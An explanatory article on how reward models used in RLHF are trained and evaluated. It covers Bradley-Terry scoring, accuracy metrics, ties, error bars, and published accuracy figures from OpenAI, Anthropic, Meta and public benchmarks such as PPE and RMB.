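# How accurately reward models predict human preferences and correct answers

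## What a reward model is and how its accuracy is measured

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the reward or score, that represents the response's quality. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, though nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Developers therefore collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and use it to score far more responses than people could read. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its origins to a convergence of economics, philosophy and optimal control.

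During training, a language model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it scores highly by mistake. It therefore matters how often the reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. Developers and benchmark builders usually report this as a single accuracy percentage, but the same percentage can mean quite different things on different tests.

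### From comparisons to a score

The best-known version of the procedure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to rank responses from a language model, four to nine per prompt, from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The training set held about 33,000 prompts and roughly ten times as many pairs. Developers also rank responses by automatic checks against a known answer or by the judgments of another language model, according to *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test set for reward models.

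The reward model starts as a language model, whose final layer normally gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Ouyang and colleagues replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network until responses that people ranked higher tend to get higher numbers.

To link scores to choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that someone prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B):

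$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The formula turns the difference of 0.8 into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69, that A is preferred. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same probability, because adding a constant to both scores doesn't change the difference. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting all scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero. Score ranges can also differ greatly between reward models, which is one reason researchers compare models by how they rank answers.

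Training minimizes a loss, a number that is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the labeler actually made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(\text{preferred response beats the other}) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(\text{other}) - r(\text{preferred})}\right)$$

If the labeler chose A in the example, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the labeler chose B, it is −log 0.31, or about 1.17. Training then adjusts the gap between the two scores in proportion to the probability the model had assigned to the rejected response (0.31 if the labeler chose A, 0.69 if B). Choosing B therefore moves the scores more than twice as much, because it contradicts the current ranking. Over many pairs, the scores settle where these adjustments balance.

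*On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists several ways real preferences fail to fit a single score: they drift over time, depend on framing, and can be intransitive when the choice is complex. Preferences are intransitive when people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, so a reward model that scores each response separately must get at least one of the three pairs wrong, however much data it learns from.

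A scalar reward model outputs one number per response. *RRC* (2026), a paper on rewards for reinforcement learning, calls this type discriminative.

Developers train a generative reward model to write an assessment before it gives a score or a verdict. A prompted judge is an off-the-shelf language model that is given the responses and asked to pick the better one, without any training for the task. *RightDiff* (2026) treats these three families as separate, while the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) counts prompted judges among the generative reward models and also describes a hybrid that writes a critique and then outputs a number. Written assessments are appealing because developers can inspect them, whereas *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the opacity of a bare number among the weaknesses of scalar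 models.

### Where developers use the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 such rounds on about 31,000 prompts. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy drifted from its starting point, to limit over-optimization, in which scores keep rising after real quality has stopped improving. They say the cycle can be repeated by having people compare responses from the latest policy and training a new reward model on those comparisons.

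In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This leaves the language model unchanged. In data filtering, also called rejection sampling, developers generate many responses, keep those the reward model scores highly, and train a language model on them.

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model ranks responses in the right order, so a correct ranking counts the same whether the scores differ by a little or a lot. Best-of-N sampling depends only on which response scores highest, but the size of the scores also affects reinforcement learning.

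### Pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy

Researchers measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses that it was not trained on, with one response in each pair labeled as better. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the response labeled better the higher score. Guessing yields 50%. Researchers choose how much the test pairs differ from the training data. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, split their data by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

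Even a model with perfectly calibrated probabilities gets some pairs wrong, because labelers disagree. In the example above, a probability of 0.69 implies that people pick the lower-scored response about 31 times in 100, and each of those choices counts as an error.

Malik and colleagues use a harder format for most of their benchmark. Each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones, and the reward model earns a point only if it scores the correct response highest. Random guessing therefore yields 25%. They chose this format because a lower chance level leaves more room between a strong model and a random one.

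Pairwise accuracy and best-of-4 accuracy are not directly comparable. On a best-of-4 item, a reward model must rank the correct response above each of three others. If it wins each comparison with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, it wins all three with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. The same model can therefore score 90% on pairs and 73% on best-of-4 items drawn from the same material. Under the same assumption, 75% pairwise accuracy becomes about 42%, which a reader could mistake for worse than chance by comparing it with the 50% baseline for pairs.

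The three comparisons are only approximately independent, because they all use the same correct response's score. If that score is too low, it may fall below the scores of several incorrect responses. With random scores, pairwise accuracy is 50%, and cubing it gives 12.5%, but the correct response ranks first 25% of the time. For a model that scores the correct response higher in 90% of comparisons, best-of-4 accuracy can range from 70%, if no two errors fall on the same prompt, to 90%, if errors always come in threes. An exact conversion requires the scores for each item. Accuracy also depends on how difficult the incorrect responses are to distinguish from the correct one, so changing the test set can affect it as much as changing the format.

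### Agreement with people and correctness

What an accuracy figure measures also depends on how the better response was determined. If human votes determined it, accuracy measures how well the reward model predicts people's choices. If a unit test, a reference solution or a rule that a program can check determined it, accuracy measures how often the reward model ranks the correct response first. One rule that Malik and colleagues use is "Answer without the letter u", which a short program can check. They preferred to base labels on correctness because human preferences are subjective.

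A reward model can predict human preferences perfectly and still misjudge which answers are correct. Given pairs with one right and one wrong answer, people might choose the right one 80% of the time because some wrong answers are fluent and hard to check. A reward model that reproduced every one of those choices would score 100% against the votes and 80% against the correct answers. Its errors on the second test would come from its training labels. A model that always ranked the right answer first would score only 80% against the votes.

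Agreement with human votes means agreement with particular people who were following particular instructions. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but they reversed the order for the final evaluations. A helpful but partly false response could win a comparison under the first instruction and lose it under the second. The contractors also had to guess what the prompt writers wanted, since they had not written most of the prompts themselves. Ouyang and colleagues therefore describe their target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

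### Ties

Some pairs have no better response. The labeling interface for InstructGPT encouraged contractors to mark ties when two responses seemed about equally good, and Ouyang and colleagues then dropped the tied pairs from training. Evaluators must also decide how to treat ties, and their choice changes the measured accuracy. If people mark 200 of 1,000 test pairs as ties and a reward model ranks 600 of the other 800 correctly, its accuracy is 75% when ties are excluded, 70% when each tie earns half a point, and 60% when every tie counts as a miss. An evaluator might count ties as misses because a scalar model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score. Forcing people to choose gives about 70% again, provided that their choices on the 200 tied pairs are close to random. Test sets without ties tend to produce higher figures because they leave out the closest calls.

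Ties can also come from the model. A prompted judge that rates each response from 1 to 10 often gives several responses the same rating. Malik and colleagues award partial credit for these ties: 0.5 if the correct response shares the top rating with one other, 0.33 if with two, and 0.25 if all four are tied, which equals the chance score. Counting shared top ratings as failures would lower the scores of judges with coarse scales but barely change those of scalar models.

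Their benchmark also includes prompts that have several correct answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. For these prompts, a reward model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one. It earns further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. An arbitrary preference for "red" over "green" doesn't lower a reward model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, but during training it would push a policy toward one of two equally good answers.

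### Sampling error

Every test set is a sample of the prompts and responses that its builders might have used, so an accuracy measured on it has a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy s on n independent items as the square root of s(1 − s)/n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For an accuracy of 63% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points and the interval is plus or minus 3 points. For 42% on 160 prompts, the size of the instruction-following part of *REWARDBENCH 2*, the interval is plus or minus nearly 8 points. Two models that score 40% and 45% on a subset of that size may well be equally good. The overall *REWARDBENCH 2* score is an unweighted average of six parts, so those 160 prompts count for as much as the 495 in the largest part.

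*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) warns that this formula is unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred items and recommends other methods. The difference is small in the example of 160 prompts, where the formula gives an interval of 34.4% to 49.6% and the Wilson interval, a common alternative, is 34.6% to 49.7%. The choice of method matters more for smaller tests and for accuracies close to 0 or 100%.

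Related test pairs cause a more serious problem. The 36 pairs from one ranking of nine responses share a prompt, a labeler and the same nine texts. Ouyang and colleagues found such pairs so strongly correlated that shuffling them into the training data as separate examples led to overfitting in a single pass. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. In the extreme case, where all pairs from a prompt succeed or fail together, each prompt counts as a single observation. With a thousand pairs from 28 prompts, a score of 63% would then have a margin of error of about 18 points instead of 3.

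A comparison between two reward models can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest if both are tested on the same items. Miller advises subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item, which partly cancels out the effect of item difficulty. If each model has a margin of 3 points, the margin for the difference is about 4.2 points when the two sets of results are treated as unrelated, but 3 points when their correlation of 0.5 is taken into account.

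## Developers' reports of accuracy on their own held-out comparisons

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they collected but held out of training. This test favors the reward model, because the held-out pairs contain the same kinds of prompts, responses from the same language models and choices by the same pool of labelers as the training data. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported between 2020 and 2023 that their main reward models agreed with labelers on about 62% to 72% of held-out pairs overall.

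### Summaries of Reddit posts

OpenAI's first experiments with the method on language models produced no such figure. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built reward models from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The reward models scored story continuations and summaries. Labelers saw four texts at a time and picked the best, so the Bradley–Terry formula became a choice among four scores:

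$$P(i \text{ picked}) = \frac{e^{r(i)}}{e^{r(1)} + e^{r(2)} + e^{r(3)} + e^{r(4)}}$$

Random guessing would match the labeler's choice 25% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues judged their reward models by how people rated the resulting policies, but those ratings proved unreliable. The policy trained on 60,000 summary labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts. The researchers suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. A reward model could have scored very well on held-out labels of this kind by learning to favor copied text.

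In the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained their labelers more closely and monitored how often they agreed with the researchers. OpenAI found these freelancers through Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge. The researchers then measured how often reward models of two sizes agreed with a labeler about which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. Both summaries came from the same language model, so a reward model couldn't succeed merely by recognizing a stronger model's output.

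| Language model that wrote both summaries | 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model trained on human-written summaries | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B model trained on human-written summaries | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B policy trained by reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.3% |

The standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so the drop in the last row is much larger than sampling error. That row is also the closest to the conditions of reinforcement learning, in which the reward model ranks responses from a policy that has already learned to score well. The reward model accounts for only part of the drop, since labelers also agreed with each other less often on these summaries (60% of the time, compared with 69% and 71% in the other two rows).

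Much simpler rules provide a baseline for judging an accuracy of 70%. On the pairs in the first row, choosing the longer summary matched the labeler 54% of the time. Choosing the summary that shared more wording with a human-written one, as measured by the ROUGE score, matched 58% of the time. The larger reward model matched about 71% of the time, 13 points more than the ROUGE rule.

The same reward model agreed with OpenAI's researchers on 78.0% of the pairs in the first row, 7 points more than it did with the labelers whose choices it was trained on. The standard error of the researcher figure is nearly 4 points, so the difference could be partly chance. On news summaries, which were not in its training data, the reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time.

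### Conversations with an assistant

Anthropic's researchers collected comparisons from open-ended conversations, which allow a much wider range of requests. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hired US-based crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and others through Upwork. The crowdworkers chatted with a language model and chose the more helpful of two responses at every turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behavior and chose the more harmful response. The main dataset contained about 140,000 comparisons, and the standard split reserved 5% of them for testing.

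Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For those trained only on helpfulness comparisons, they summarized held-out accuracy with a fitted formula, in which P is the number of parameters and D the number of training comparisons:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \,\log\frac{D}{8 \times 10^{4}}$$

With 52 billion parameters and 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives an accuracy of about 72%. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1.0 percentage point and doubling the model size adds about 0.5. If they are base-10, both gains are less than half as large. Stiennon and colleagues had found gains on summaries of about 1.1 points per doubling of data and 1.8 per doubling of model size.

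If the logarithm in the formula is natural, rising from 72% to 80% through data alone would take roughly 200 times as many comparisons, or about 17 million. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold that far. It may also not be general, because when Bai and colleagues trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons instead, accuracy changed abruptly between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion.

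Reward models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa, probably because the two sets of labels often favor opposite responses. If someone asks for help planning a bank robbery, a detailed plan is the more helpful response and a refusal is the less harmful one. A reward model that has learned to favor detailed help will rank the plan above the refusal, which is the wrong order in a harmlessness comparison. Training on a mixture of both datasets largely solved the problem, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture.

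### Errors and score differences

A reward model with an overall accuracy of 72% should be more accurate on pairs whose scores are further apart. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts an accuracy of 62% when the two scores differ by 0.5, 88% when they differ by 2 and 95% when they differ by 3. Bai and colleagues checked these predictions against held-out choices and found that they matched the helpfulness models' accuracy very closely, while models trained on the mixed data were slightly underconfident. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found similarly good calibration in a 417-million-parameter reward model trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, using a test set of 50,719 pairs.

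Errors are therefore most common on pairs with similar scores, and even a well-calibrated model will have low overall accuracy on a test set with many of them. Training the policy tends to create such pairs. When Bai and colleagues tested only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised it. They attributed this to good responses being harder to tell apart, appearing less often in the training data, and having scores that lie closer together. For this reason, they expected diminishing returns from reinforcement learning, and they collected new comparisons from their latest policies roughly every week to keep the reward model up to date.

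### Labelers whose choices were not in the training data

Some of a reward model's accuracy might come from learning the habits of particular labelers. To test this for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the choices of four groups, and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each group had served once as the test group, and ran the procedure with three random seeds.

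The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy (plus or minus 0.4 points) and those of the unseen group with 69.6% accuracy (plus or minus 0.9). An appendix to the paper calls the higher figure "inter-group", which could suggest the opposite, but the main text is clear that accuracy was lower for the unseen group. The 2.8-point drop is small compared with the total error, since the models were already wrong about 28% of the time on labelers in the training groups.

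The unseen labelers were still very similar to the others. All five groups came from the pool that OpenAI had screened, partly by checking whether candidates ranked responses as the researchers did, and all followed the same guidance. OpenAI also hired a separate, unscreened group, but used it to evaluate the finished policies, not to measure reward model accuracy. The 69.6% therefore measures how well a reward model predicts the preferences of new labelers from the same screened pool. Accuracy for the general public could be quite different.

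Ouyang and colleagues chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model, although models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out data, because the larger models trained less stably and required far more compute to use in reinforcement learning. A developer's published accuracy therefore describes the reward model it chose to use, which may not be the most accurate one it could have trained.

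### Clear and close preferences

Meta published the most detailed breakdown in *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, had to choose between two responses from different versions of the chat model, and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, starting from checkpoints of the chat model, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters. It held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing.

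| Annotator's rating of the preferred response | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Safety model on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model's accuracy falls by 26 points from the clearest preferences to the weakest. Accuracy near 50% in the weakest category is expected, because the annotators were close to indifferent and a different annotator might well have chosen the other response. Indifference is a weaker explanation for the model's errors on "significantly better" pairs, almost one in five of which it ranked the wrong way round.

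The overall figures depend heavily on the mix of pairs. A simple average of the four categories is 66.0% for helpfulness and 72.9% for safety. Both overall figures are lower, so the test sets must be weighted toward weak preferences. The gap is especially large for safety, possibly because most safety comparisons involved no clear difference in safety. Both responses were safe in 47% of them and unsafe in 35%. The safety model's 14-point lead on the clearest pairs does not show in the overall figures, which are about the same for both models.

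Part of the slope may come from the way Meta trained the models. Touvron and colleagues added a margin, m, to the usual loss and made it larger for stronger preferences:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(\text{other}) - r(\text{preferred}) + m}\right)$$

With a margin of 1, the preferred response must score 1 point higher to produce the same loss as it would without the margin. Training therefore pushes the reward model to score the two responses further apart in pairs that annotators found clearly different. The researchers report that the margin improved the helpfulness model's accuracy, especially on those pairs.

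Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different responses matters most for improving the chat model. This is plausible early in training, when good and bad responses are far apart, but less convincing for the method Meta used through most of its training rounds, in which the chat model generated many answers to a prompt and the reward model selected the best. The top few answers are likely to be close in quality, and the reward model was least accurate on close comparisons. A single wrong choice among them does little harm, but a consistent bias could accumulate over many rounds.

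### The same reward model on other developers' data

Touvron and colleagues also tested their reward models and two public ones on comparisons that other organizations had collected. The public models were one from the Open Assistant project and SteamSHP-XL, from the group that created the Stanford dataset.

| Test set | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Open Assistant | SteamSHP-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
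| Meta, helpfulness | 63.2% | 56.2% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Meta, safety | 62.8% | 64.5% | 53.4% | 43.8% |
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 72.0% | 55.4% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 71.0% | 74.7% | 68.4% | 34.2% |
| OpenAI, summaries | 75.5% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 54.7% |
| Stanford, human preferences | 80.0% | 65.2% | 55.0% | 75.7% |

Meta's helpfulness model did worse on Meta's own two test sets than on any of the others. Its accuracy was 63.2% on Meta's helpfulness comparisons, 72.0% on Anthropic's and 80.0% on Stanford's. The 72.0% is almost exactly what Bai and colleagues' formula gives for Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's data. This suggests that most of the gap between Meta's 63% and Anthropic's 72% on their own data came from differences in the comparisons, rather than from Anthropic having a better reward model.

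Meta's results on outside data call for some caution because its researchers had added public preference datasets, including Anthropic's and Stanford's, to the training data, so the models were familiar with the style of these comparisons. Results from the two public reward models show how much this familiarity can matter. SteamSHP-XL, for example, reached 75.7% on the Stanford data but only 52.8% on Meta's helpfulness comparisons, barely better than guessing. It scored 34.2% on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which is worse than chance. Bai and colleagues had found the same pattern when training and test labels were based on different qualities.

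Meta's researchers prompted GPT-4, without further training, to pick the better answer in each helpfulness pair, and it agreed with Meta's annotators 58.6% of the time. It did better than the two public reward models and Meta's safety model, but worse than Meta's helpfulness model, which had the advantage of being trained on choices made under the same guidelines.

### Figures from 2024 to 2026

Later figures from a software guide and two research papers mostly fall in a similar range. None comes from a laboratory's report on a flagship chatbot, so they are weak evidence about the reward models behind today's leading systems.

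In the 24.09 release of its guide to NeMo-Aligner, a toolkit for training language models, NVIDIA gives a validation accuracy of 69.57% for its worked example of reward model training, as a reference point for engineers who follow the same steps. OpenAI had reported almost the same accuracy for summaries four years earlier, but the match means little because the test pairs differ.

*DualEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating language models, compares a proprietary reward model with a public one on 891 pairs for which people had picked a winner.

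| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Weighted by the number of pairs, the averages are about 75% and 62%. The test excluded ties, which raises both models' accuracy. The highest figure for any domain, 87.5% on math, comes from only 120 pairs, so its margin of error is about 6 points in either direction. Even the lower end of that range is above the proprietary model's results for the other types of prompt, so the kind of task affects how predictable people's choices are. On the same pairs, the two reward models differed by 17 points on coding and math, and by 6 on miscellaneous prompts.

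Long documents seem to be harder. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) covers models that write a list of grading criteria for each research question, which is then used to score long reports. Versions trained only on a reward for matching human preferences picked the preferred report in about 65% of held-out pairs. General criteria written by people did little better than chance. For the same trained versions, the average score gap between preferred and rejected reports was 0.36 to 0.38 times the standard deviation of the gaps, a ratio called Cohen's d. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, this implies an accuracy of 64% to 65%, which agrees with the measured accuracy. Preferred reports scored higher on average, but the gaps varied so much that the rejected report scored higher in about a third of pairs.

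### Differences between the tests

Developers' own figures are most useful for comparing reward models within one organization, where the labelers and rules stay the same. Conditions differ between organizations in ways that can shift accuracy by several points.

| Reward model | Labelers | Conditions that affect difficulty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 6.7B | Freelancers trained by the researchers | Both summaries from one language model | 62.3% to 70.8% |
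| Bai and colleagues, 52B | Crowdworkers chosen for their writing | Weakest preferences removed | About 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 6B | Screened contractors | Ties removed | 72.4%, or 69.6% on unseen labelers |
| Touvron and colleagues, helpfulness | Annotators hired through vendors | Forced choice, "unsure" pairs kept | 63.2% |

Meta's breakdown allows a rough estimate of how much leaving out close pairs raises accuracy. If its four strength categories were equally common, removing the weakest would raise the helpfulness model's average accuracy from 66.0% to 69.7%. Anthropic left out such pairs by keeping only comparisons in which the crowdworker had expressed more than the weakest available preference. Meta instead filtered its safety data by leaving out every comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one. Some of those choices were probably mistakes,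 and a reward model that ranked the safe response higher would have been marked wrong on them.

All three developers counted the labeler's choice as correct, even when the labeler had no practical way to check the responses. Bai and colleagues didn't expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and noticed that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

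## Benchmarks scored against human votes

Public benchmarks allow direct comparison of different developers' reward models because every model ranks the same pairs. One such benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), is based half on votes by members of the public and half on verified answers.

### Votes from Chatbot Arena

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read responses from two anonymous language models, and vote for the better response or a tie. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, selected 20 popular, high-ranking models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They favored models that had already gone through RLHF because they expected those models' responses to be harder for reward models to judge. They drew 50,000 votes so that each model appeared about equally often, removed duplicates,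 personal information and potentially harmful conversations, and kept a sample of 16,038 pairs.

The votes came from 6,120 people, an average of fewer than three each. About 55% of the prompts are in English, and the rest are in more than 120 other languages. Frick and colleagues leave out ties when they calculate accuracy, but even if a third of the votes were ties, the margin of error would be less than 1 percentage point, much smaller than for most of the developers' own test sets.

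A vote records which response one visitor liked better on one occasion. The visitor wrote the prompt and knows what it was for, whereas OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT often had to guess. But nobody tells visitors what to value, and the vote doesn't show whether they chose for accuracy, tone or layout. It also doesn't reflect anything they learn later, such as whether the code runs. Each pair has only one vote, and most other people might have voted differently, so even the best possible predictor would get some votes wrong.

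### Accuracy on single votes

In 2024, Frick and colleagues found that the best of the trained reward models they tested matched about two-thirds of human votes. An ensemble of language models prompted to act as judges did slightly better.

| Predictor | All prompts | Math prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of prompted judges | 68.6% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o as a prompted judge | 67.7% | 72.6% |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 68.6% |
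| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| Length-only rule | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 55.8% |

Five of the 13 trained reward models, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, did worse than the length-only rule. The ensemble gained 5 points on math prompts, compared with 2 for Athene-RM-70B, perhaps because a judge that writes out its reasoning can work through a problem before choosing.

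A year later, much smaller reward models had caught up. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight scalar models, each with at most 8 billion parameters.

| Language model used as the starting point | Accuracy on PPE votes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 66.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 69.1% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 69.5% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 70.6% |
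| Llama 3.1, 8B | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, with additional training pairs | 79.8% |

The model with 1 billion parameters matched the 2024 score of Athene-RM-70B. Accuracy rises steadily with size through the first six rows, then jumps. The two 8-billion-parameter models that scored 70.6% and 77.3% were trained on the same 26 million pairs, yet the 6.7-point gap between them is larger than the gain from Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 8B. The gap may be due to the choice of starting model or to test pairs leaking into the training data.

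Results from 2026 show no general move toward 80%. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) compares several trained reward models, including the Qwen3-based 8B model, which scored 70.6%, but neither of the higher-scoring Llama-based ones. All the others scored between 52.3% and 64.7%. The paper's own two models, which produce a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, reached 62.5% and 63.0%. Both use the internal network of an older scalar model that scored 63.1%, so the new design barely changed how well they predicted votes. The 79.8% from 2025 is still the highest of these figures.

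### Rankings of whole models

Each PPE pair also identifies the language models that wrote the two responses. Frick and colleagues could therefore treat a reward model's choices as votes, rank the 20 language models by them, and compare the result with the ranking from human votes. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones:

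$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of language models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Athene-RM-70B's choice differed from the human vote one time in three, yet its rank correlation was 0.93. With 20 models, this means a model's two ranks typically differ by about two places.

Averaging explains much of the contrast. Each language model appears in about 1,600 pairs. Suppose voters prefer model A in 60% of its pairs, and a reward model matches 66% of the votes, with errors equally likely whichever response won. The reward model then picks A in most of the pairs that A won and, by mistake, in some that A lost:

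$$0.60 \times 0.66 + 0.40 \times 0.34 = 0.532$$

A's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 3.2. These scattered errors multiply every model's lead or deficit by 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32, so the models' ranking stays the same apart from chance variation.

If the reward model is still 66% accurate but all its errors go against A, perhaps because A writes short answers, it picks A in only 60 − 34 = 26% of the pairs. The table shows the range in which A's measured share would fall 95% of the time.

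| Number of pairs | Scattered errors | Errors that all go against A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.4% to 63.0% | 17.4% to 34.6% |
| 1,600 | 50.8% to 55.6% | 23.9% to 28.1% |
| 10,000 | 52.2% to 54.2% | 25.1% to 26.9% |

If errors are scattered, 100 pairs are too few to show that A is above average, but 1,600 are enough. Adding more pairs when errors are shared only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

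The 2024 results include some near each extreme. The last column below shows the typical difference in rank (the root mean square) that each correlation implies. A random ordering would give a difference of about eight places.

| Predictor | Accuracy on votes | Rank correlation | Typical difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 2.1 places |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1.7 places |
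| Length-only rule | 59.8% | 0.34 | 6.6 places |

The length-only rule predicts single votes better than the Skywork model does, but it ranks the language models badly because it consistently favors those that write longer responses. Trained reward models can also favor longer responses. Eurus-RM-7B matched 62.0% of all votes but only 39.8% of those in which the shorter response won.

Many of the Skywork model's disagreements with voters probably favored language models that voters rate highly overall. Such disagreements lower accuracy without necessarily changing the ranking. If a stronger model wins 60% of votes against a weaker one, a reward model that always picks the stronger one is only 60% accurate, but it ranks the two correctly. Random errors alone probably can't explain the Skywork model's result. At 56.6% accuracy, they would shrink a 10-point lead to 1.3 points, which is less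 than the margin of error on 1,600 pairs, so the ranking should have been noisier.

That skill is of little use in training, where the responses usually all come from one policy and the reward model has to tell good ones from bad. In its summary of PPE, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, LMArena (the organization behind Chatbot Arena) therefore suggests using accuracy for tasks that rank individual responses and rank correlation for tasks that rank models.

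### RMB

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, ICLR 2025) covers 49 scenarios chosen in advance, whereas PPE covers whatever visitors asked. Of the 49, 37 concern helpfulness, in tasks such as translation, coding and role-play, and 12 concern harmlessness, in areas such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. The roughly 3,200 prompts come from real users, are all in English, and yielded more than 18,000 pairs.

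The preference labels, however, come from a language model. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo first listed five features that a good response should have, then used them to score responses from 14 language models on a 5-point scale. Zhou and colleagues paired responses with different scores but left out pairs whose scores differed by more than about 2.5 points, because those would have been too easy. To check the labels, they had three people judge a sample of 200 pairs. These judges agreed with GPT-4 Turbo 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness.

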